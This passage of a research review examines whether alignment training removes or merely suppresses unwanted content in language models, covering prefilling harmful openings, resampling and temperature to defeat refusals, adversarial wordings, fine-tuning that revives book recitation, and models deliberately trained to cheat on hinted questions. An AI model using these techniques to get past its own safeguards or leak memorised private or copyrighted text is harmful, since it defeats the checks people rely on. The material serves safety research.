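The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. If both models give every token the same probability, D(k) is zero. Suppose a response can open only with a refusal or with compliance, and the base model refuses 10% of the time and the aligned model 99%. Then D(1) is about 2.2. If both models give the same probabilities for the second token, D(2) is zero, however harmful that token is.

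For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was far higher over the first few tokens than later in the answer. Changing only the opening tokens can still make a harmful answer very rare, because the probability of the whole answer is the product of its token probabilities.

Suppose a base model starts a certain harmful answer with probability 0.5 and, once it has started, completes it with probability 0.2, so the overall probability is 0.1. If training cuts the first probability to 0.001 and leaves the second unchanged, the overall probability falls to 0.0002. The model now gives the answer 500 times less often, but once the first token is in place, it is as likely to complete the answer as the base model was.

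Ordinary alignment training does little to change the later tokens of a response. The example responses that people write rarely begin to comply and then refuse partway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that already refuses from the start rarely produces harmful openings to penalise. The training objective also commonly penalises moving away from the starting model, so its theoretical optimum is a reweighted version of that model's outputs.

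Base models can also continue a refusal. The Llama-2-7B base model gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the requests, but when the experimenters began its response with an apology and a refusal, the rate fell to 2.1%. For Gemma-7B, the same opening reduced the rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. Much of an aligned model's apparent safety may therefore be a pretrained habit that the model has learned to trigger during alignment training.

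The reverse test gives the best evidence that alignment is shallow. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the aligned Llama-2 model produced harmful content 42.1% of the time, rising to 57.0% with forty tokens. Training had made the model unlikely to begin an answer without refusing, but had not made the rest of such an answer safe. The divergence alone is weaker evidence because any two competent models tend to agree more as a text goes on and fewer plausible continuations remain.

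How shallow the changes are depends on the training method. Further training on responses that start badly and then recover cut the five-token figure to 2.8%. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares how strongly standard DPO and a staged version suppress the tokens of unsafe responses in three models. Between tokens 20 and 100, average suppression was 3.3 for standard DPO and 9.0 for the staged version. Even standard DPO suppressed unsafe tokens well beyond the opening, as expected from a method that trains on whole rejected responses.

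A model may also continue to write harmful content even when its activations distinguish that content from harmless text. The tests in *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) interrupt a response with the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. The paper reports that the model's activations at this marker separate harmful from harmless responses more clearly as the response gets longer. Alignment training need not have created this distinction, because Lee's probe detected toxicity in a base model that had received no alignment training.

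### Blocking recitation without changing the weights

Memorised text provides the clearest case of suppression without removal. Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, located recall within a passage by comparing the model with a reference model that had seen less of the same text:

signal at token t = log P_model(token t) − log P_reference(token t)

If a memorised sentence gives someone's phone number, both models can predict the word "is" before the number, so the signal for that word is close to zero. Only the model that has memorised the sentence can predict the digits, so their signal is high. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the tenth of tokens with the strongest signal accounted for between 30% and 89% of the total positive signal.

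The signal tracks exposure to the text. In ordinary passages from the Pile, tokens with a positive signal were 7.7 times as likely as other tokens to fall within a 20-token verbatim reproduction. But the experimenters acknowledge that a high signal on a single token can also reflect useful learning. A model trained on an article about a newly discovered planet should assign the planet's name a higher probability, even if it cannot reproduce a sentence from the article.

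One method of blocking recitation adds a detector at one layer of the model. When the activations at a token cross a threshold, the program adjusts them to make the memorised continuation less likely. On the test passages, this reduced exact recitation by Pythia-6.9B from 89.3% to 7.0%. The weights did not change, so the model still had everything it needed to recite the passages, and switching off the correction would bring the recitation back. Recitation can therefore fall by more than 90% without any memorised text being removed from the model.

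Successfully blocking recitation of the passage does not show where the model stores it, because recitation depends on many steps and disturbing any one of them may interrupt it. The correction was also not very selective, since perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by about half on unseen text.

In one test, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on personal records that appeared either three or eight times. Without the correction, the model reproduced 77% of the records with three copies and all of those with eight. With the correction, it reproduced 1% and 84%, respectively. This fits the claim that frequently repeated text is harder to suppress, though the test compares only two repetition counts and the correction is not alignment training. The correction may also have disturbed the three-copy model more, since that model's score for useful performance fell from 0.61 to 0.22, while the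 eight-copy model's fell from 0.60 to 0.47.

### From surviving parts to returning behaviour

The survival of the parts behind a behaviour does not mean that the behaviour will return. A model also needs toxic vectors for harmless tasks, such as translating a rude novel or moderating a forum, which require information about what swear words are and when people use them. Any capable model is therefore likely to contain such vectors, including one that never abuses anybody.

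The experimenters brought the behaviour back by multiplying key vectors, deleting selected neurons or writing the start of the model's answer. Someone using a chat service cannot do the first two, and often cannot do the third. An ordinary request can have the same effect only if its wording puts the model into a similar internal state. The 2024 experiments by Jain and colleagues make it plausible that some wordings do this, because their adversarial inputs produced internal states similar to those produced by safe inputs. Only tests of the model's outputs can show how often this happens.

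Internal measurements would be more useful if they could predict the results of those tests. Lee and colleagues ask whether researchers could judge how easily a model's alignment can be undone without having to prompt the model, but they leave the question open. For the hypothesis about memorised text, a good internal measure would need to predict which passages will return. Checking that a vector survives in the weights is not enough, since nearly every vector does.

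It is also uncertain how far these findings apply to current models. The studies described here that directly examine toxic neurons or token depth mostly used models with 8 billion weights or fewer, released by 2024. Size made a difference even within that range, as the most toxic neurons accounted for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 medium but only 3% in Llama-3.1-8B. The idea that a few neurons are responsible for abuse was partly based on a quirk of one small model. The more general finding, that DPO makes small changes throughout the network, held in all four models.

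Some behavioural evidence from newer models comes from He and colleagues, who studied GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, both released in 2025. They found that supervised fine-tuning often left bad behaviour easy to reactivate, but on Qwen3-4B it suppressed the habit of following planted hints quite durably. They had implanted these behaviours by fine-tuning, so the results may not apply to behaviour learned in pretraining.

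I would expect retention to carry over to newer models better than the details of token depth.

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the decision to refuse may come hundreds of tokens before the reply begins. Comparing the reply's first few tokens would miss it. Outside researchers also cannot look for toxic vectors or wrappers in most leading models, because developers keep the weights private.

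## Can further training bring suppressed content back?

Further training can bring back large amounts of memorised text. After researchers fine-tuned three commercial models on one novelist's work, the models recited long passages from other novelists' books, which were not in the fine-tuning data. Results for suppressed unwanted dispositions are more mixed, with some returning after a little retraining and others barely returning.

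### Reciting books after fine-tuning

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors. They cut each book into excerpts of 300 to 500 words and had GPT-4o summarise the plot of each. They then fine-tuned the models to turn a summary back into the original excerpt. Finally, they gave the models summaries from books left out of the fine-tuning data and sampled 100 responses to each summary.

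Their measure, bmc@5, is the percentage of a book's words that at least one response reproduces exactly as part of a run of five or more words. Phrases that already appear in the prompt don't count. For example, if the only match with a 600-word story is one run of six words, the story's bmc@5 is 1%.

Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o had an average coverage of 7.36%, and its longest run in any of the 81 books was 26 words. Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned all three models on Haruki Murakami's novels and tested them on 51 books by 32 other authors, where average coverage was 48.54%. For Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*, GPT-4o's coverage rose from 6.26% to 72.25% and its longest run from 18 words to 425. The choice of Murakami made little difference, since five randomly chosen pairs of training and test authors gave almost the same coverage.

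The averages overstate how much the models recited. For a 100,000-word novel, 100 responses per excerpt produce about ten million words, so common phrases have many chances to match. When Liu and colleagues compared the fine-tuned models' responses with unrelated books, the average coverage was 11.10%. GPT-4o's original score of 7.36% is therefore not evidence of memorisation, and part of the 48.54% is due to chance.

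Even 11.10% probably understates the role of chance. A response that retells a scene from the right book will share its names, objects and events, and so match more five-word phrases than a response about another story. A better control would use books published after the models' training data ended, which the models could summarise and expand but not remember. Without one, it is hard to interpret middling scores such as GPT-4o's 25.3% coverage of Zadie Smith's *On Beauty* after fine-tuning, where the longest run was only 19 words.

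The long runs are much better evidence of memorisation, but they are concentrated in certain books. Runs of at least 50 words cover about 69% of *Coraline* for GPT-4o, but only around 3% of an average book in the Murakami experiment.

A book's popularity partly explains the difference. Across the books, the number of ratings on the review site Goodreads had a rank correlation of 0.704 with average coverage. The dose claim predicts this, since popular books are copied and quoted more often. But the number of ratings is only a proxy for repetition count, and popular fiction may also contain more stock phrases. The correlation also doesn't show that alignment training suppresses popular books less effectively. The models may have memorised more of them in pretraining, leaving more for fine-tuning to bring out.

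### Did the aligned model still have the text?

Llama 3.1 405B allows a more direct test of whether memorised text is suppressed or removed, because Meta released both the base model and an aligned, instruction-tuned version. Liu and colleagues measured the same books at each stage. The base model's coverage reached 92.0%, with a run of 2,680 words. The instruction-tuned model's coverage ranged from 10.5% to 24.5%, depending on the book. Fine-tuning that model on Murakami raised coverage to between 49.7% and 80.3%. Recitation of two French novels also returned, although the fine-tuning data was entirely in English.

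The instruction-tuned model must have kept much of the text, because a model that had never encountered these books could not have learned them from Murakami. The missing control therefore matters very little here. The fine-tuned model's best score was still below the base model's. Either instruction tuning had erased some of the text or this particular fine-tuning did not bring all of it out, and the scores do not show which.

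It is less clear what instruction tuning had suppressed. The prompt asked for an excerpt in the style of a named author, and an original scene in that style is a good response. In the examples that Liu and colleagues print, GPT-4o wrote such scenes before fine-tuning and did not refuse. Fine-tuning made the memorised text (the secret recipe in the shortbread example) more likely once the model had agreed to answer. The experiment therefore does not show whether recitation and refusal are connected, or whether a model that recites novels has also become readier to help with dangerous requests.

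### Undoing alignment or teaching recitation?

Liu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning restores a model's access to memorised text that alignment had suppressed. Another explanation is that fine-tuning teaches the model a new behaviour, reciting memorised text when given a summary. The models had probably memorised parts of Murakami's novels in pretraining. Recalling those parts would have been an easy way to predict the target text during fine-tuning, and the behaviour could then have carried over to other authors' work.

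As controls, Liu and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright and widely available online, and with 5,736 machine-written stories credited to an invented author. They tested the resulting models on *The Handmaid's Tale*. The models trained on Woolf recited about as much as those trained on Murakami, while those trained on the machine-written stories produced almost no long runs of the book's text. This suggests that neither fine-tuning in general nor practice at expanding summaries is enough to bring the text back.

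However, both readings predict this result. A model cannot learn to recite from stories it has never memorised, so the machine-written stories would neither teach the habit nor reconnect the model to its memories. They also differ from published novels in style, and the comparison used only one test book. Unpublished novels by human writers would make a better control, since they would differ from Woolf's mainly in that the models had not seen them before.

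The Llama results suggest that fine-tuning restored the ability to recite the books, because the base model could recite them before any instruction tuning. But fine-tuning could restore recitation without undoing the rest of alignment. Giving the fine-tuned models harmful requests would test whether it did. They should refuse less often than before if fine-tuning on novels weakened alignment generally, but about as often if it only made them recite fiction.

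### Relearning without being taught

Research on unlearning also has to separate recall from teaching. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) call recall "relearning" and teaching "learning". They point out that an earlier study retrained a model on the first three Harry Potter books and then asked it questions that those books answer. A correct answer could therefore come entirely from the retraining.

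Hu and colleagues therefore kept the answers out of the retraining data. In one experiment, they applied gradient ascent, which adjusts the weights to make chosen text less probable, to question-and-answer pairs about ten invented authors. They then retrained the model on pairs that did not mention a particular book by each author, and checked whether it would produce the missing titles again. In another, they made Llama-2-7B unlearn Harry Potter material, retrained it on passages without any sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger", and tested whether it could again give the character's name.

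When the unlearning had been light, the missing words came back more than 70% of the time in both experiments. They came back less often after more unlearning, which agrees with Luo and colleagues' finding that a language becomes harder to relearn after long training without it. More retraining did not always help. In the experiment with invented authors, the success rate fell when retraining went beyond 40 steps.

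Leaving out the answers works well as a control if the model couldn't guess them. For example, a model that had never seen the title of an invented author's book would have almost no chance of producing it from facts about the author's other books. But Hermione's name almost certainly appeared many times in Llama-2's pretraining data, so its return may reflect that older knowledge rather than the text the experimenters added. The name's return is still evidence of retention, but it doesn't show where the retained knowledge came from.

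Fine-tuning a model to test whether it still holds suppressed content works least well for dangerous knowledge. Hu and colleagues report that fine-tuning on public medical articles made an unlearned model give hazardous biological information again. They made sure the articles did not directly answer the test questions, but a capable model can sometimes work out an answer by combining the articles with its general knowledge of biology, even if it never learned that answer.

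The test therefore needs the same kind of control as the plot-twist experiment, in this case a model with the same general knowledge that never saw the hazardous text. The test would show that the unlearned model had kept something from that text only if it did better than the control after both were fine-tuned on the same articles. Such controls are expensive to pretrain, though models trained on filtered data are close approximations.

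Unlearning can also damage a model more generally. He and colleagues found that gradient ascent made their models' responses incoherent, and that later fine-tuning restored normal performance. Almost any fine-tuning might raise the scores of a model in this state, because a coherent model can express what it knows. The knowledge would have survived unlearning, but its return would not show that the retraining data had any special connection to it.

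Researchers also disagree about which data brings forgotten content back. Hu and colleagues emphasise related subject matter. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* argues that similar sentence structure matters more and that topic has only a limited effect. For example, if all the forgotten questions ask where somebody was born, training on similarly worded questions about other people might bring the answers back. The paper reports that varying the structure of the text to be forgotten made unlearning faster and benign relearning weaker.

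A shared format may also have helped in the book experiments, because the models saw the same prompt template in fine-tuning and testing. The format alone cannot have been enough, since the machine-written stories used the same template.

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a mathematical account of how training on related text might bring back forgotten answers. Training on one token changes the probabilities of others, in a direction and by an amount that depend on how the model represents them. Unlearning may make the forgotten answers improbable without removing these connections, so a training step on a related article could make the answers more probable again even though the article does not contain them. The paper presents this as a candidate explanation, and only for unlearning methods that work by changing token probabilities. Whether a given article has this effect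 depends on the sum of many small influences, some of which will make the answers less probable.

### Suppressing habits that training put there

To test whether a disposition has returned, researchers have to count how often the model misbehaves, because there is no missing title or long passage to look for. He et al. did this with two "model organisms", models they had deliberately trained to misbehave in a specific way.

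The first is the model that cheats on multiple-choice questions by following planted hints. The second is a version of GPT-OSS-20B that He and colleagues fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code. It then gave harmful answers to open-ended questions unrelated to programming. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from 0 to 100 for how well they fitted human values, and 29.5% scored below 30, the threshold for misalignment.

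He and colleagues then tried to suppress each habit. They used supervised fine-tuning to train the cheating model on 1,000 questions with planted hints, each paired with sound reasoning and the right answer. The broader misbehaviour had no trigger to target, so they used 500 general safety examples. They also tried gradient ascent and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt, scores them, and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

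GRPO learns little from a prompt once nearly every response to it is good, because there is no contrast within the group. The model then gets almost no practice at recovering from a bad start. Their new method, Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (PEARL), is meant to supply that practice, and builds on the finding by Qi and colleagues that alignment mainly affects the opening tokens of a response. It works as follows:

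1. The misbehaving model writes 50 responses to each training prompt, and the program keeps those that show the unwanted behaviour.
2. The model to be corrected may first go through a short round of supervised fine-tuning.
3. For each prompt, the program sets up a blank start and two bad starts, each of which is a saved response cut off at a random point.
4. The model writes several continuations from each start. The program scores only the new text, compares it with other continuations from the same start, and updates the weights.

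Suppose that, after a bad start, three of four continuations give the planted answer and score −1, while one recovers and scores +1. The average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87. The successful continuation is 1.73 standard deviations above average and the others are each 0.58 below, so the update strongly favours recovery. If all four fail, the program discards the group.

PEARL was very effective at first, cutting the cheating rate on GPT-OSS-20B to 2.0%, compared with 6.6% for GRPO and 44.7% for gradient ascent. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, GRPO without a supervised warm-up failed completely, leaving the rate at 74.8%, while supervised fine-tuning and PEARL reduced it to 3.9% and 1.6%.

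### Does the habit return?

He and colleagues then trained the suppressed models further, either on the original cheating examples or on 6,000 harmless maths and coding problems. The table shows the cheating rates for GPT-OSS-20B. Prefix-SFT is supervised fine-tuning on recoveries from bad starts. He and colleagues do not report its result after harmless training.

| Suppression method | After suppression | After 500 cheating examples | After 2,000 cheating examples | After 6,000 harmless examples |
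|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 7.5% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
| Prefix-SFT | 8.4% | 9.5% | 35.4% | – |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 9.4% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 5.8% | 21.8% | 4.1% |

Cheating returned strongly after 2,000 examples, and harmless training roughly doubled the cheating rate for each method tested. Prefix-SFT was no more durable than ordinary supervised fine-tuning, so showing the model bad starts does not alone explain PEARL's advantage. PEARL also has the model produce its own recoveries and rewards those that succeed, which seems to matter.

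These figures are hard to compare with the model's original tendencies. Even after harmless training, the suppressed models cheated much less often than the original GPT-OSS-20B, whose rate was 26.1%. Retraining on the 2,000 cheating examples brought three of the four above that rate, but those same examples had taught them to cheat originally. The retraining took about 16 weight updates, against nearly 190 in the original training, which suggests that the cheating returned quickly. Confirming this would require giving the original GPT-OSS-20B the same 16 updates and measuring how much it learned to cheat.

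Ordinary supervised fine-tuning was more durable than PEARL in one case, on Qwen3-4B. The two methods tied at a cheating rate of about 7.5% after 500 cheating examples, and supervised fine-tuning did better after 2,000. He and colleagues attribute this to its training data, which directly targeted the hints. That can only be part of the explanation, because supervised fine-tuning with the same kind of data was much less durable on GPT-OSS-20B.

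The insecure-code experiment comes closer to having the right control. The "Base" row of its results starts with a misalignment rate of 1.45% and an average score of 83, the same average score GPT-OSS-20B had before training on insecure code. This row therefore appears to show the original model learning from insecure code for the first time. The other rows show models that had already learned to misbehave and then gone through suppression.

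| Model before retraining | No retraining | 2,000 insecure-code examples | 18,000 insecure-code examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model ("Base") | 1.5% | 13.3% | 26.5% |
| Trained to recognise its own writing | 5.2% | 14.1% | 25.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.8% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
| GRPO with supervised warm-up | 3.2% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| PEARL with supervised warm-up | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.7% |

If this reading of the "Base" row is right, the models that had once misbehaved relearned the behaviour no faster than a model that had never misbehaved learned it, and most were much slower. Jain and colleagues found the opposite for plot twists, which returned faster in models that had once learned to write them. If relearning speed were the only test, even supervised fine-tuning would count as removing the behaviour.

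That conclusion would be too optimistic, because the suppressed models had also received safety training that the original model had not. This training may have made them resistant to insecure code, and so hidden any head start left over from their earlier misbehaviour. A fair control would give the original model the same 500 safety examples before exposing it to insecure code.

The model trained to recognise its own writing gives some idea of what the fair control might show. Its suppression data was news summaries with no examples of safe behaviour, yet it relearned at almost the same rate as the original model. This is modest evidence that little of the earlier misbehaviour remained, although the margins of error are too wide to rule out a small head start.

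PEARL's advantage does not seem to depend on the choice of judge model or on extra computing power. PEARL's training rewarded responses that GPT-4o-mini scored highly, and the same model did the main evaluation, but three other judge models also rated PEARL the most durable of the methods compared. PEARL also samples three times as many responses per prompt as standard GRPO. When He and colleagues gave GRPO the same number, in a comparison without the supervised warm-up, misalignment after 18,000 examples was 1.50% for GRPO and 0.12% for PEARL.

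Harmless training did not bring the broader misbehaviour back. Training on the 6,000 maths and coding problems cut the misalignment rate from 3.62% to 0.88% in the model where supervised fine-tuning had suppressed the misbehaviour. The same kind of training also cut the cheating rate from 74.8% to 5.2% in the Qwen3-4B model on which GRPO had failed. Further training can therefore weaken unwanted behaviour as well as revive it, depending on the behaviour and the state of the model.

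Behaviour learned in pretraining may be harder to suppress than these implanted habits, because the pretraining data may have contained far more examples of it, in far more varied contexts. Applying PEARL to such behaviour would also require bad responses to cut into starting points. The base model could perhaps generate them, but they would cover only the kinds of misbehaviour the developer had thought to look for.

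## Can paraphrase or a change of decoding bring it back?

Most users cannot retrain a model, but they can reword a request, send it again and, on some services, set the temperature. These changes don't alter the weights, but they can still bring back suppressed content, because some refusals depend on the wording or on random sampling, and repeated sampling finds memorised passages that greedy decoding misses. However, a change that makes refusal less likely can also make word-for-word recitation less likely, so the two factors of the risk may not rise together.

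### Rewording the request and rewording the answer

"Paraphrase" can refer to the request or to the answer. A customer who wants a bakery's secret shortbread recipe might reword the request until the model stops refusing. Or the model might give the recipe with "a quarter of a kilo" where the original has "250 grams". A filter that looks for exact copies would miss that answer, even though its content is memorised.

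Wording can strongly affect whether a model refuses. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, gave aligned models with 1 billion weights 1,212 prompts, each combining one of 300 harmful requests with one of 91 adversarial wordings. They sampled 20 responses to each prompt and recorded how often the models did not refuse. The models tended to refuse the plainest requests and to answer without refusing under the most effective wordings, but the most effective wording varied between models. The same wording was most effective on both models in 67% of cases when they shared a pretraining run and differed only in the order of their alignment examples, and in 27% of cases when they came from separate pretraining runs. A wording that works on one model is therefore a poor guide to what will work on another. People wrote these wordings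 to defeat safeguards, so the results may not apply to a user who simply rephrases a question.

Rewording a request can also make memorised text harder to extract, since a long prompt copied word for word from a passage helps to extract it. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) tested mild changes to the prompt in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*. They prompted GPT-3 and PaLM with 100 words from licences, speeches, novels and song lyrics, after doubling the spaces or changing the case. The models still often continued with memorised text, but least often when the prompt was in capitals. A thorough rewording would presumably reduce extraction further. The models that recited novels from plot summaries did so at length only after fine-tuning.

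The same paper shows that a filter against exact copies can still let near-copies through. The filter rejects any token that would complete a run of ten tokens found in the training data, and the program then picks another. This made the output of GPT-Neo models less similar to the original passages, but the models still produced near-copies with a misspelling, a changed space or "&" in place of "and". GitHub's coding assistant Copilot, which had its own filter against copied code, reproduced a well-known function after the experimenters changed the naming style of the variables in the prompt.

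The filter that Ippolito and colleagues tested held only ten-token runs that occurred at least ten times in the Pile, so it could not have caught every exact copy of rarer text, although they describe it as perfect against verbatim copying. Some of the remaining similarity may therefore be verbatim copying that the filter missed. In a separate, clearer test without a filter, they found up to twice as many memorised passages when they counted close matches as well as exact ones, though they acknowledge that a human reader might not accept every close match as a copy.

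None of these near-copies is a full paraphrase. An answer that kept the facts of a passage but none of its phrasing would pass any such filter, and nobody could tell from the answer alone whether the model had memorised that passage or learned the facts elsewhere.

### Temperature and the decision to refuse

A model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit. The program divides the logits by the temperature T and then converts them into probabilities. Suppose a response can open with only two tokens, one that begins a refusal and one that begins an answer, and the refusal token leads by d logits. Then:

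P(no refusal) = 1 / (1 + e^(d/T))

When refusal leads by 5 logits, the non-refusal rate is 0.7% at temperature 1 and 7.6% at temperature 2. Doubling the temperature halves the effective lead, which here makes a non-refusal about eleven times as likely.

For a request that the model usually answers, a higher temperature has the opposite effect. If the answer token leads by 1 logit, the non-refusal rate falls from 73% at temperature 1 to 62% at temperature 2. Raising the temperature moves the non-refusal rate towards 50% for both kinds of request, so its effect on the model's average depends on the mix of requests.

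Repeated sampling can get past a refusal even at the same temperature. If a model has a 1% chance of not refusing a particular request, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 independent samples will not be a refusal. The same calculation may not hold when 1% is an average across requests. A model that always answers one request in 100 and always refuses the other 99 has that average, but sampling again would not change its response to any of them.

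### How often do refusals flip?

Larsen (2025, *The Instability of Safety*) tested how often repeating a request changes the outcome, using 876 harmful requests and four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request 20 times, with five random seeds (numbers that fix the program's random choices) at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. Another model labelled every response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance.

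Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label. Higher temperatures made this more common. Among the five responses at temperature 0, labels differed for 7.8% of requests on average, compared with 19.4% at temperature 1.

Labels should never differ at temperature 0, because greedy decoding should give the same response every time. In practice, small rounding differences in the hardware can change which token has the highest probability, and Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical responses to only 17.6% of requests. The judge also gave mixed labels to some sets of identical responses. Many of the differences between labels were minor. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the share of requests with mixed labels fell from 24.9% to 11.4%.

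Labels varied most at temperature 1, but full compliance was lowest there, at 3.0%. Larsen suggests that responses at this temperature may have been too incoherent to count as help. Alternatively, the models may have begun to refuse some borderline requests they had answered consistently at lower temperatures, as the two-token formula predicts. Partial answers may also have become more common, in which case the non-refusal rate could have risen while full compliance fell.

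Larsen also estimates that a user would need a median of two attempts to obtain full compliance, but this covers only the 454 pairings of model and request that produced at least one compliant response, or 13% of the total. A request that the model answers one time in a hundred has an 82% chance of producing 20 refusals in a row, so it would usually be missing from that group. The estimate therefore describes the weakest refusals and leaves out most of the failures that take many samples to find.

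Requests for copyrighted text were the least stable. Larsen classed 89% of them as unstable, compared with 22% of requests about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. The models complied fully with 45.9% of the copyright requests, which made up about an eighth of the set. That is enough to account for nearly all the full compliance in the experiment.

This result may not support the hypothesis, even though copyrighted passages are the kind of text that a model might have memorised. The judge checked only whether the model had complied and didn't compare its response with the original, so an invented passage would count as well as a recited one. Larsen attributes the result to uncertainty in the models about whether reproducing copyrighted text is harmful, which would make the refusals unstable whether or not the model had memorised the text.

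### Extraction as a probability

For memorised text, researchers can calculate the effect of repeated sampling directly. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, replace the usual yes-or-no test with two numbers. A passage is (n, p)-discoverably extractable if n independent attempts, each starting from the passage's own opening, have a probability of at least p of producing the rest of it at least once. If q is the chance of success on a single attempt, the condition is:

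1 − (1 − q)ⁿ ≥ p

A single run of the model over the passage gives all the token probabilities needed to calculate q, so checking this doesn't require sampling n times.

In one example, greedy decoding failed to extract a passage from Pythia 12B because one token in the passage was only the second most likely at its position. Sampling produced the whole 50-token continuation 16.2% of the time. Four attempts would give a better than even chance of producing it at least once, and fourteen would give over 90%.

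Hayes and colleagues tried to extract 10,000 training emails from Pythia models, using both greedy decoding and sampling at temperature 1 from the 40 most probable tokens at each step. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of the emails from the model with 2.8 billion weights, while sampling could extract up to 9.04% given enough attempts. For the model with 12 billion weights, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. But greedy decoding can also overstate how much memorised text users are likely to see. With the smaller model, sampling needed more than 169 attempts per email to match the greedy rate with near certainty.

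With enough attempts, a model might produce a passage by chance. As a control, Hayes and colleagues calculated how often the smaller model would reproduce emails it had not trained on. With 500,000 attempts, 0.3% of these emails had at least a 90% chance of appearing, compared with 4.4% of the training emails. However, the control emails came from a collection used to test spam filters, while the training emails came from the energy company Enron. Business emails may contain more standard phrases that a model can guess, so unseen emails from a similar company would have made a better control.

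They also looked at telephone numbers that appeared in the training data with different frequencies. Sampling outperformed greedy decoding by a wider margin for numbers that appeared more often. This is direct evidence for the dose claim under a change of decoding, although it comes from a base model and harmless text.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, applied the same method to 200 books and 14 models. They moved through each book ten characters at a time, gave each model 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%.

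Most models had memorised little of most books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of a random sample of passages from a large collection of books, but essentially all of George Orwell's *1984*. In the first Harry Potter novel, 91% of the text lay in passages that the model would produce at least once in a hundred attempts, and 43% in passages that it would produce at least half the time. For *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel, the figures were 0.38% and 0.12%. Chance cannot explain these results, because the method found almost nothing in books published after the models' training, apart from copyright notices and popular quotations.

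The book experiments used models that continue text and excluded those trained to chat. They show that sampling can extract a great deal of memorised text when the model does not refuse.

Exact matching also understates how often a model produces a recognisable copy. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) estimate the total probability of all continuations within a few token edits of the original. Over a trillion sequences differ from a 50-token passage by two tokens or fewer, which is far too many to check individually, so their program keeps only the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step. The result is a lower bound on the total.

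Llama 1 13B produced the exact text of a passage from *The Great Gatsby* 14% of the time, and counting two near-copies raised the total to at least 36%. On Wikipedia, OLMo 2 32B could reproduce 1.42% of passages exactly and 2.57% when small differences were allowed. Some passages had no chance of being recited exactly but an over 85% chance of being recited as a near-copy. This can happen when the model has memorised the rest of the passage very well but ranks one token, such as an unusual spelling, outside its top 40.

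### Why a higher temperature can mean fewer leaks

Drawing more samples raises the chance of seeing a memorised span at least once, as long as each sample has a nonzero chance of producing it. Raising the temperature, by contrast, makes each well-learned token slightly less likely, and these reductions compound over the length of the span.

Suppose refusal leads by 5 logits, as before, and the model must then recite a memorised span. For simplicity, suppose each token in the span has a single competitor and a probability of 0.99 at temperature 1. At temperature 2, that probability falls to about 0.91. The table shows the chance that a single sample avoids refusal and recites the whole span.

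| Length of span produced | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 0.61% | 2.9% |
| 50 tokens | 0.40% | 0.063% |
| 500 tokens | 0.0044% | about 10⁻²⁰% |

Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 makes a ten-token leak nearly five times as likely, but a 50-token leak less than a sixth as likely. A leak of about 28 tokens is equally likely at either temperature. With 100 samples, the chance of seeing the 50-token span at least once is about 33% at temperature 1 and 6% at temperature 2. For longer spans, a tester would do better to keep the temperature at 1 and take more samples.

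In a real model, each token competes with tens of thousands of others, so a high temperature would usually damage recitation even more. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* avoided random sampling on the similar grounds that it encourages new text over copied text. The results of Hayes and colleagues are compatible with this, because their main experiments kept the temperature at 1 and varied the number of attempts.

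The trade-off is much weaker for unsafe answers that do not have to match a particular text. If a thousand differently worded answers would all be harmful, replacing one word with another does little to reduce the risk. A higher temperature could then raise the chance of a harmful answer until the text became too incoherent to be useful. Larsen did not sample above temperature 1 or separate incoherent responses from refusals, so the experiment cannot show where that point lies. A better test would sample an aligned model with known memorised passages at several temperatures, and record refusals, exact copies and usable answers separately.

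### ChatGPT outside its chat format

An older experiment on ChatGPT shows how much a prompt alone can change the amount of memorised text a model produces. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (Cooper, 2024), a doctoral thesis, describes how ChatGPT seemed to have memorised far less of its training data than other models. A prompt that made it stop responding like a chat assistant then caused it to emit training data 150 times more often. OpenAI had not published the training data, so the experimenters checked the output against a substitute dataset.

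Chat training had evidently left the memorised text in place. As with the novels, the low rate of reproduction in ordinary conversation was not necessarily due to refusal, since a chat assistant normally answers in its own words.

Alignment may not account for all of the 150-fold increase. Barmina and colleagues found that their base models recited little after an everyday sentence. But a single common word, such as "The", brought out about as much training text as the opening of a training document, or more, in three of four pairings of model and corpus. A base model with no chat training might therefore also recite more when producing free-running text than when answering a question. Giving the same two kinds of prompt to ChatGPT and to its base model would show how much of the increase was due to alignment.

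## What does theory say about frequency and reactivation?

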